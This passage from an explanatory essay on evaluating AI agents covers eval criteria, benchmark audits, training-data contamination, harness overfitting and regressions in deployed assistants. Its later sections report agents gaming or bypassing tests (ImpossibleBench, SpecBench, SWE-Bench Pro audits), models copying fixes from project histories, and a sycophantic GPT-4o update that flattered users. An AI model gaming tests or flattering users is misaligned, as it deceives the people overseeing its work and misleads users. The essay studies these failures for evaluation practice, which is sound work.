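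Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. They added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two participants had required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun, but later decided it was enough if most were. One participant who hadn't graded first said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. However, grading first didn't prevent later changes.

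Shankar and colleagues conclude that a team can't fully settle its criteria before people have judged some outputs. That is plausible, but a study of nine volunteers in a single short session can't show that it is always true. The study also didn't measure whether the revised criteria produced better evals.

If the drift is common, a team that writes its evals first should treat the criteria as a draft. When it changes a criterion, it should regrade older transcripts. Otherwise it may judge two versions of its agent by different standards.

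The study also gives some support for writing criteria early. Eight of the nine participants were pleased with the criteria the tool suggested, and one said they helped with writer's block. A draft can help people get started, provided they feel free to change it. It can also help keep them from lowering the standard without noticing. Accepting "most" instead of "all" may have been a sensible correction, or it may have been a concession to what the model could do. If the shop's agent often leaves out where it sent a refund, someone who reads 50 such transcripts may come to accept the omission. With a written criterion, the staff would at least have to decide to drop it.

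### Should evaluation ever stop?

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents* that evaluation should continue throughout a system's life, with results from live use continually leading to new tests and changes to the agent. Anthropic uses nearly the same name for a narrower idea.

They based their method on a review of 134 academic sources and 27 industry tools, frameworks and platforms. In 93 per cent of the academic sources, evaluation took place only before release, compared with 44 per cent of the industry ones. Only 29 per cent of the academic sources reported using the results to improve the system, compared with 81 per cent of the industry ones. Xia and colleagues designed a process in four steps to fill these gaps:

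1. Plan the evaluation from users' goals, legal requirements and the system's design, giving priority to the most serious risks.
2. Build test cases from existing benchmarks, expert knowledge and, where needed, invented data.
3. Test the system before release and keep evaluating it in live use.
4. Use the results to adjust the running agent, redesign it where necessary and update the tests.

The review shows that researchers seldom study agents after release, but it doesn't show that this process produces better agents. To gather evidence that it does, Xia and colleagues applied the process to an assistant for Australian tax professionals. Tax experts helped write the test cases, and the team found and fixed problems such as irrelevant citations. But the researchers worked on the project mainly before release, so they tested the continuous part of the process only in simulations. They also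 didn't compare the project with a similar one that didn't use the process.

They found further support in three reports from practitioners, but they had already cited two of these when describing the process, so the agreement is weak evidence. It is still sensible to keep evaluating after release, since customers will make requests that the staff didn't expect. Both sides of the dispute can accept this, because a team can do it whether or not it wrote its first evals before building.

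### Does the team already know what success looks like?

Much of the disagreement is about this question. The shop knows what its records should contain after an exchange, and that the agent must never reveal another customer's address, so it can write evals for both before building anything. It probably doesn't know how much explanation customers want, so it should read some conversations before writing a rubric for that.

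A team can also be wrong about what it thinks it knows. Husain and Shankar give the example of an agent that correctly follows a policy of handing refund requests to a person. The team might realise that customers find the process frustrating only after reading several conversations. An eval written from the policy would have passed all of those conversations.

Interviews with practitioners fit this explanation. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build agents for software engineering and surveyed another 80. They found that teams increasingly define their evaluation early and use it to guide each change. Such teams can often check success by running code. In contrast, van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people, many of whom worked on products such as chatbots and writing assistants, and found that 12 began with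 informal checks. One kept a list of what he liked and disliked in the output and turned it into criteria. Another thought the evaluation tools should come before the features, but admitted that his team hadn't formalised its evaluation.

The two groups also differed in other ways. Most of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed worked at large technology companies, which can afford more testing, and 18 of the 20 said they had no reliable way to tell whether their agent's output was really good. Having a test early doesn't mean the team has defined success correctly. Some interviewees said they used existing tests as the standard simply because they were available, even though those tests could reject a better solution.

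In practice, the two sides recommend similar things. Anthropic also advises teams to start with tasks based on real failures and to read transcripts regularly. In its workshop *Eval-driven agent development* (2026), participants start with an agent that already works, though unreliably, and only then write ten test cases. On the other side, the notes to an interview with Husain and Shankar in Lenny's Newsletter describe good eval prompts as "living product requirements documents", which is close to Anthropic's view that evals define success.

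They still differ over a new feature with unclear requirements and no transcripts. Anthropic would write tasks to find out whether the requirements are concrete enough to start building. Husain and Shankar would invent some requests, run them through a rough version and read the results. The shop could do both with little effort by writing five exchange tasks, running them on a prototype, and revising them after reading the transcripts.

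### What would settle it?

Both sides argue from experience. Anthropic draws on its own products and those of its customers, while Husain and Shankar say they have helped more than 50 companies. Neither compares teams that wrote evals before building the system with similar teams that wrote them afterward.

A fair test would give many teams the same brief, model and number of working hours. Half the teams, chosen at random, would write their evals before building. The others would build a rough version and read 100 transcripts before writing any evals. People who didn't know which method a team had used would then grade the finished agents on new conversations with real customers. The study should also record how many evals each team threw away and which serious faults its evals missed.

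The teams should build two kinds of feature, one with clear rules, such as exchanges, and one without, such as advice on choosing a kettle. If what matters most is whether a team knows what success looks like, writing evals first should compare more favorably with reading first on exchanges than on advice. The study would need many teams, since hundreds of participants weren't enough to settle the effect of test-driven development. A large company could run a cheaper version by randomly choosing the order for each new feature.

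## How often are the evals themselves wrong?

Some of the shop's tasks will be faulty, whether it writes them before or after it builds a feature. A faulty task can fail good work or pass bad work in every trial, so running more trials doesn't help. Most of the evidence on how common faulty tasks are comes from public coding benchmarks, because anyone can inspect their tasks. Audits of two widely used benchmarks have put the share of faulty tasks between 5 and 37 per cent, depending on the benchmark and on what counts as a fault.

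### Five kinds of fault

| Fault | How it might look at the shop | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The grader requires a detail that the agent couldn't know | The refund must carry the code "DMG-01", which isn't in the policy | Too low |
| The grader checks for work that nobody requested | The customer wants only a refund, but the grader also looks for a replacement kettle | Too low |
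| The grader is too weak | It checks that a refund exists, but not the amount | Too high |
| The instructions are misleading | The agent's policy gives a 14-day limit, but the grader applies 30 days | Too low |
| The model has already seen the answer | The task and its solution were in the training data | Too high |

The SWE-bench Verified task pylint-4551 has the first fault. A user of pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code, wanted the diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value something holds. The programmer who made this change created a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by that name. The issue doesn't mention the name, so many valid solutions fail with an import error, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains.

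Another task, sympy-18199, has the second fault. The issue is that a function for solving equations about remainders misses the answer zero when the number it is given divides exactly. But the original pull request fixed three issues, and the hidden tests cover all three. OpenAI often saw models fix the described issue and then fail the tests for the other two.

A mismatch of a single character can make a task's instructions misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the task description called for one space but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the description would fail.

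Weak tests are harder to notice because the agent passes. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which Django has to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 solutions passed even though they would break if the password were stored as a number.

Yu and colleagues used language models to write stronger tests for about half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. About one in five solutions that had passed the original tests failed the new ones (2,184 of 11,041). The leading agent dropped to fifth place, and its score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent.

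Some of those rejections may be unfair, because strengthening a test can make it too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues found new tests tied to details of the original repair in 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed them before their main evaluation. Even the password test is debatable, since the issue doesn't appear to mention passwords stored as numbers.

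### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove faults like these. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500. According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), the reviewers flagged unfair tests in 61.1 per cent of the original tasks.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the remaining tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and a further team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required particular implementation details. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description, and the other 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous problems.

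The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 tasks in the audit. OpenAI picked them because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs, and a model is especially likely to fail a task with an unfair test. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, which is about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. That is a minimum, because the other 362 weren't audited. Choosing tasks this way was also a poor way to find weak tests, which are more likely to be among the tasks that a model passes.

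### Answers in the training data

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified and their solutions are public, and many companies train models on public code, so models may have seen the solutions in training. OpenAI first noticed this problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and suggested that it was added in Django 4.1 or 4.2. It was added in 4.1, so the model was using knowledge of a later version of Django than the one it was supposed to repair.

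To find out how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and could change its approach between turns. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, recalled a four-line change and quoted the programmer's comment above it word for word.

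This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI reports evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but gives no figure for the effect. Contamination probably matters most on tasks with unfair tests. An agent working only from the issue has to guess the name `get_annotation`, while one that has memorized the original repair can reproduce it.

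OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

According to the paper that introduced SWE-Bench Pro, a professional engineer reviewed every problem, removed ambiguous tests and confirmed that each problem could be solved. But OpenAI found many faults when it audited the 731 public tasks in July 2026.

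An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and studied the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation five months after making it.

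The true figure could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through. The reviewers also disagreed about the kind of fault. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agent-assisted review.

### How can a model pass 80 per cent of a benchmark that is 30 per cent broken?

In eight months, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. If nobody could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70 per cent. The leading model must therefore have passed some of the broken tasks, and the audit's figures show roughly how many:

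| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Tasks passed at 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Broken tasks passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks whose main fault is weak tests | about 30 | about 69 |
| Passes on tasks with another main fault, at least | about 26 | about 36 |

These minimums assume that the model passed every sound task. If it passed only 90 per cent of them, it must have passed 153 of the 249 tasks that the engineers judged broken.

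Weak tests explain part of this, because they make a task easier to pass. But even if the model passed every task whose main fault is weak tests, at least 26 to 36 of its passes would be on tasks with a different main fault. Most of those other faults make a task unfair but not impossible. An agent may guess the name that a hidden test requires, work it out from similar names elsewhere in the code, or remember the original fix.

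A model may also find the fix during the test, as Cursor saw Claude Opus 4.8 do. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

The score alone can't show how a model passed these tasks, and the companies that publish the scores acknowledge part of the problem. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 included a note on evidence of memorisation beside its SWE-Bench Pro score, and that Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar footnote. Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI for publishing its audit results without listing the broken tasks. With that list, anyone could recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone.

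### What independent audits found

Epoch AI estimated that far fewer of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were invalid, roughly 5 to 10 per cent. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), a recent academic audit, gave a higher estimate and looked only for tests that are too strict. Aggarwal and Hu gave two language models each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct repair would pass. They flagged a task if both models answered that some would fail.

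Aggarwal and Hu first tested these judges on 206 tasks that earlier evidence had sorted. The judges caught 89 per cent of the tasks known to be too strict and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of those known to be fine. They then flagged 23 per cent of SWE-bench Verified and 35 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro. Correcting the Verified figure for the judges' mistakes, with the formula the shop would use for its own judge, barely changes it. The Pro figure is less certain because Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks known to be fine.

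*SWEPatchTest* (2026) needed good tests for a different purpose and judged them by a broader standard, which included how thoroughly they checked the repair. It kept 461 of the 731 Pro tasks after an audit by a language model and a manual review.

| Audit | Benchmark | Faulty tasks | What counted as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Verified | 5–10% | The task is invalid |
| OpenAI | Verified | At least 16% | The task is extremely difficult or impossible to pass |
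| Aggarwal and Hu | Verified | 23% | Some reasonable correct repairs would fail |
| OpenAI | Pro | 27–34% | Strict or weak tests, missing or misleading instructions |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Pro | 35% | Some reasonable correct repairs would fail |
| *SWEPatchTest* | Pro | 37% | The tests are of low quality overall |

Some of the disagreement comes from these definitions. A test that requires one exact error message is too strict by Aggarwal and Hu's standard, but if nearly every agent writes that message, the fault has little effect on scores. The definitions probably don't explain all of the disagreement, because OpenAI's minimum for Verified is well above Epoch AI's highest estimate even though OpenAI's wording sounds more demanding.

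Aggarwal and Hu also tested whether the faults they flagged were real. From the 30 leading agents, they collected 2,186 solutions that had failed only the tests for the issue itself. They had a language model loosen the requirements that weren't in the description, then graded the solutions again, and 61 per cent passed. Loosening any test lets more solutions pass, so they did the same to tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29 per cent of the failed solutions passed. The difference suggests that many of the original rejections were unfair, though some of the solutions that now passed were surely wrong. If every solution that now passed were correct, the agents' scores would rise by up to 12 points.

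VentureBeat reports that Datacurve, which makes coding benchmarks, drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro, ran ten set-ups three times on each, and had an LLM judge assess the solutions. By the judge's verdicts, the benchmark rejected 24 per cent of correct solutions and accepted 8.5 per cent of wrong ones. For DeepSWE, Datacurve's own benchmark, the figures were 1.1 and 0.3 per cent. Datacurve has an interest in that result, but *SWEPatchTest* also found far fewer poor tests in DeepSWE, keeping 110 of its 113 tasks.

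The likely reason is how the tasks were made. Programmers wrote the tests in both SWE-bench sets to check a particular repair, not to judge other people's. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's tasks as written from scratch, with graders that check what the software does rather than how the agent wrote it. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) found a similar pattern across several other benchmarks. A third or more of the tasks had tests that depended on unstated details when the task descriptions came from release notes or a language model's summaries. Almost none did when someone had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests.

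It is less clear whether these faults change which model comes first. Ding removed the affected tests from one benchmark and found that the ranking held up. In Aggarwal and Hu's experiment, 28 of the 30 leading agents moved up or down the ranking, by up to ten places. A buyer can probably trust a large gap between two models more than the order of several models with similar scores.

### Smaller cases

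CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent and later 95 per cent. Most of the gain came from a change of harness, though Anthropic presents it mainly as a case of faulty grading. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's maintainers, replacing their standard harness with Claude Code raised the score to 78 per cent. The older Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code than in the standard harness.

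The rest of the gain came from correcting nine tasks. The maintainers had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within the range they would expect from those results. When all three runs gave the same number, the grader accepted only that number, with no allowance for rounding. In other tasks, the agent had interpreted an ambiguous question in a valid way that the grader didn't accept. The maintainers marked eight tasks as correct after checking them by hand, and removed the ninth because it needed data from a web address that no longer worked.

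They hadn't noticed these problems earlier because the best agents scored only about 20 per cent when they built the benchmark. A grader's mistake on a hard task stays hidden until some agent gets the right answer.

METR, a research organisation, measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Several of its tasks told the agent to reach a certain score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. Anthropic notes that this penalised models such as Claude for following the instruction, while models that ignored the stated goal did better. When METR (2026) revised its tasks, it removed 15 of 170 and changed the definitions of 40, generally because a description was confusing, an agent could easily game the scoring, or the scoring contained an error.

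The airline task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed by finding a loophole is harder to classify. If the airline is happy for customers to use the loophole, the task is wrong and should accept the better solution. If it isn't, the policy is wrong and the agent did what the policy allowed. The airline would want to know either way, but it would find out only if someone read the transcript.

### Catching faults before they distort the score

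Anthropic recommends writing a *reference solution* for each task, meaning a known correct result that passes every grader. This shows that the task is possible and the graders work. It doesn't show that they are fair, since the original repair in pylint-4551 passes its own tests. The shop should therefore also give the grader a different correct solution and some wrong ones. For the kettle task, the staff could try these:

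| What the staff give the grader | Correct verdict | Likely fault if the verdict differs |
|---|---|---|
| £38 refunded to the card, after looking up the order by number | Pass | The grader doesn't work |
| The same refund, after finding the order by email address | Pass | The grader is too strict |
| The whole £62 order refunded | Fail | The grader is too weak |
| No refund, but a message promising one | Fail | The grader is too weak |

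The last row is useful because *τ-bench* once counted empty responses as successes, according to CORE-Bench's maintainers. At the shop, an agent that does nothing leaves the correct records whenever it should refuse a refund. Those tasks also need a check that the agent explained the refusal.

Aggarwal and Hu's results support Anthropic's warning that a pass rate of zero usually points to a broken task. Their judges flagged 85 per cent of the Verified tasks that none of the 30 leading agents solved, but only 5 per cent of those that at least 90 per cent of the agents solved. The staff should still check a task with a pass rate of zero before dismissing it as broken, because some tasks are simply too hard.

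Reviewing only failures would miss the faults that make scores too high. In a talk described in Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, Marius Buleandra of Anthropic said that a new model appeared to beat the previous one by nine points on a data-analysis eval. He read the transcripts before reporting the gain and found that the new model tended to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a fault in the harness. After he fixed the fault, much of the gain disappeared.

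METR routinely checks successful runs in case the agent may have exploited the scoring. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspect runs, which several people review before METR publishes a result.

Anthropic also advises having two experts agree on the verdict, which catches many unclear tasks but not all of them. SWE-bench Verified still had unclear tasks after three experts had reviewed each one. Anyone who has seen the expected answer may find it more obvious than it is. One of the shop's staff could therefore write the task while another works out the correct final records from only the customer's message and the policy. If their answers differ, the task needs more detail.

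Private tasks are the main protection against contamination. CORE-Bench's maintainers kept a second set of papers undisclosed from the start, to use once agents passed 80 per cent. But privacy makes other faults harder for outsiders to find. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI announced a score of 73.1 per cent for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding benchmark without disclosing what was in it or how anyone had checked it. The shop doesn't have to convince outsiders, so it loses little by keeping its tasks private. It also has to keep them out of the agent's instructions. If someone adds the kettle conversation to the instructions as an example, the task no longer tests how the agent handles a request it hasn't seen.

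When the staff find a faulty task, they should correct it for every version they compare. *CORE-Bench Hard*, the benchmark's public ranking, lists a manually checked score of 95.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, but only automatic scores for the other entries. Some of those might also rise if someone checked them by hand. If the shop's staff examined only the new version's failures and overturned the unfair ones, the new version would look better than the old one even if the two were equally good.

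## Does a higher score mean a better system for its users?

Even if the shop has corrected its faulty tasks and the newest version of its agent still scores higher than the old one, customers may not notice any improvement. The staff kept each change because it raised the score, which makes the score a less reliable guide to how the agent will do elsewhere.

### Hill-climbing

Practitioners call this way of working *hill-climbing*. A team runs its suite, sorts the failures by cause, changes one thing in the prompt or the agent harness, and runs the suite again. The team keeps the change if the score rises and reverses it if the score falls.

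Cline's *A practical guide to hill climbing* describes how three of the company's staff spent a weekend running its coding agent on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and fixing the faults they found. The agent's score rose from 47 to 57 per cent.

Some of the fixes would help anyone who uses Cline. For instance, the agent previously couldn't see when a command had failed, and it sometimes assumed success without checking. Another fix raised the time limit from 10 minutes to 40. That may have helped the score more than it helped users, who might not want to wait so long. Cline doesn't report how much each fix contributed.

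The rise is nine tasks. If we treat the two scores as separate samples, the gain is about 1.3 standard errors, so it could be due to which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. Cline published only the totals, but by Wang's rule of thumb, a task-by-task comparison would put the gain at about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Variation between runs is a less likely explanation. Before making any changes, Cline ran one set-up six times and got scores between 43 and 49 per cent, so 57 is well above that range. The agent probably got better at these 89 tasks. But Cline chose its fixes by studying failures on these tasks and measured the improvement on the same ones, so the higher score is little evidence that the agent got better at other tasks.

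### Overfitting to the suite

*Overfitting* means adjusting a system to features of its test tasks that other tasks don't share. Suppose every customer in the shop's refund tasks happens to write "broken" or "cracked". The staff add an instruction to offer a refund when a message contains either word, and the score rises. Then a real customer writes that the lid of her new kettle won't close. Her message contains neither word, so the agent sends her a page about cleaning kettles instead of offering a refund.

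The usual defence is to test the finished agent on held-out tasks, like those the shop kept aside when choosing among variants. Trivedy, in *Better Harness*, describes how LangChain automated hill-climbing in 2026 with this safeguard:

1. The team gathers evals from its own ideas, records of real use and public datasets, and labels each by the behaviour it tests.
2. It divides each category into tuning tasks and held-out tasks.
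3. It runs the unchanged agent on both sets.
4. An automated process reads transcripts of the failures and makes one change to the harness, such as a new instruction or a clearer description of a tool.
5. It checks whether more tasks now pass and whether any that used to pass now fail. If something broke, it tries to repair the damage in the next round without losing the gain.
6. People review the changes and look for instructions that fit only the tuning tasks.

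LangChain tried this on an agent that asked users too many follow-up questions. One of the instructions that the process added was not to ask for details the user had already supplied. The results were:

| Model | Tuning tasks | Held-out tasks on choosing tools | Held-out tasks on follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 of 5, then 4 of 5 | 7 of 8, then 7 of 8 | 2 of 6, then 6 of 6 |
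| GLM-5 | 0 of 5, then 5 of 5 | 6 of 8, then 7 of 8 | 1 of 6, then 6 of 6 |

Almost all of the held-out gain was in follow-up questions, the habit the new instructions addressed, so the change would plausibly help real users too. But the numbers are very small. Even if no held-out task got worse, the exact test the shop used gives a p-value of 0.13 for Sonnet and 0.03 for GLM-5.

Larger studies are less encouraging. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) automatically tuned a harness on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. Three models' average pass rate on those 34 tasks was 63.2 per cent both before and after tuning.

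Tuning did help in long computer games unfamiliar to the models. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score on 25 games rose from 43.3 to 77.5 when the agent could revise its harness as it played. But it revised the harness separately for each game, so the result doesn't show that the improvements would carry over to a new game.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, tried to measure how much of the gain from tuning a harness comes from overfitting. They tested three tuning methods with 11 models on four benchmarks, and found 21 combinations with a significant gain. They removed every benchmark-specific shortcut they could find in each tuned harness and ran it again. They also ran the original harness with as much computing as the tuned one. On average, the shortcuts accounted for 54 per cent of the gain and the extra computing for 14 per cent.

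These averages depend heavily on two benchmarks with obvious patterns to exploit. In one of them, a set of simulated household tasks, some tuned harnesses got a perfect score on the tuning tasks without using the language model. Ding and colleagues found few shortcuts on SWE-bench Verified. Yet with two models for which they found none, the tuned harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks. Picking the best of many noisy scores could produce that result by itself.

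An average can also rise while the hardest tasks become harder for the agent. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes a harness tuned to classify text and then applied to new datasets. The harness slightly improved the chance of success on the first attempt for two of these datasets, but for all of them it reduced the share of cases that the agent got right at least once in 64 attempts.

### When held-out tasks miss the problem too

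Held-out tasks don't reveal overfitting to a peculiarity they share with the tuning tasks. LiveMath, one of Ding and colleagues' benchmarks, has multiple-choice questions about research mathematics. In 21 of the 35 tuning questions, one choice stated that another choice was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. This choice was the right answer all 21 times, and all three tuning methods produced agents that simply picked it.

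The pattern was the same on the held-out questions. With the smallest model, the tuned agent correctly answered all 53 questions containing that choice, but only 22 of the other 71. Its total held-out score would not have shown this difference.

Sometimes the tasks are sound but the score leaves out something that matters. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people start aiming at it. Suppose the shop's grader checks that the agent gives the refund's amount, destination and arrival date. The staff reword the instructions until every refund message contains all three. The agent then repeats these details in every later reply, even when the customer is asking whether the kettle comes in blue. It also passes the held-out tasks, because the same grader scores them and doesn't penalize repetition.

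The shop therefore needs other checks. Someone who hasn't seen the agent's instructions can write new tasks from recent conversations. These tasks are less likely to share the peculiarities of the old ones. The staff should read transcripts of trials that passed as well as those that failed. They can remove one instruction at a time and rerun the suite to see which instructions still help.

### Passing tests without doing the task

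A coding agent that can see the tests may try to pass them instead of doing what the user asked. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often this happens by changing the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written task and telling agents to follow the written task. An agent could then pass only by breaking that instruction. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the altered tasks in one version of SWE-bench, but 2.9 per cent in a set of simpler programming problems.

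The rate also depended on what the agent could see and do. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the rate fell almost to zero, although the agents also did worse on the original tasks. On another version of SWE-bench, letting agents stop and ask for a person's help cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less.

Those models are now old, and more recent ones differ widely. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited successful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro for evidence that the agent had deliberately bypassed the task. They found it in 24 per cent of the tasks they compared for Claude Opus 4.7, 73 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 11 per cent for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. The test conditions weren't the same for every model, so we can't attribute the differences to the models alone.

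An agent can also pass the visible tests by doing only part of the job. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 30 programs, such as a database. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests used several features together, as the specification required. For the database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test did both in one query.

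Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, and the worst gaps were larger on bigger programs. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent gamed the tests. Some of it may be unfinished work, since an agent can build each feature without gaming the tests and still fail to connect them, but the user gets a faulty database either way. The shop has a similar reason to test conversations in which a customer wants to cancel one order and get a refund on another.

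### Would programmers accept the code?

Few studies compare eval scores with the judgement of the people who would use the result. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is one of the clearest. METR asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. The solutions came from five models released between 2024 and late 2025. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each solution.

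The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs and accepted 68 per cent of them, even though the projects had accepted them all. To allow for the maintainers' strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent. If the maintainers accepted a model's solutions to 34 per cent of the tasks, for example, METR counted this as 50 per cent.

After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 points lower by the maintainers' standard than on the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Sometimes the code worked but was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. In more serious cases, it broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem.

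METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had a single attempt, while human programmers normally revise their work after a review. The study also covered only 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects, and better instructions might have prevented some of the complaints about style.

Maintainers might look more favourably on newer models' code, but passing the tests is no longer enough to show it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 per cent of the tasks in a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. A team choosing among models that score this high would learn more by having its own programmers review some of the models' code.

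### Three changes that made Claude Code worse

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect | Purpose | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Avoid waits so long that the program seemed frozen | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
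| Deleting old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Make it faster and cheaper to resume work | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Word limits in the agent's instructions | 16 to 20 April | Make the agent less wordy | Worse code |

The evals did detect that the first change, to medium effort, made results slightly worse on most tasks. It also made waits much shorter, and Anthropic considered this a good trade, but users disagreed. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, so it restored the higher one. The evals couldn't measure how much users would mind the slightly worse results.

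The second change was meant to make Claude Code delete its old reasoning once after an hour's break, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, sometimes including reasoning from the step it was working on. It carried on with the task but increasingly lacked a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits sooner, because the system had to keep reprocessing text that it would normally have stored.

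This bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole system, and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only after a long break, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Starting every trial afresh makes an eval repeatable, but an eval that does this and runs each trial without a break would never trigger such a bug, even though real users take long breaks every day.

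The third change limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final reply. Anthropic's evals had shown no decline during several weeks of internal testing. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evals. One showed a 3 per cent drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits. A suite as small as the shop's would usually miss a drop of this size.

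The three changes affected different users at different times. At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evals nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. It says specific examples sent in by users made the diagnosis possible.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that might make the agent less capable will get a trial period, more evals and a gradual release. More employees will also use the exact public version, which could reveal faults that no eval covers.

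### An update that users liked at first

A year earlier, OpenAI had released a harmful update partly because users seemed to like it. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. The model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), evals of a new version of its model generally looked good before launch. So did the *A/B test*, which compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of people using the old one. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no eval for sycophancy in its launch process and decided to trust the users' response. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

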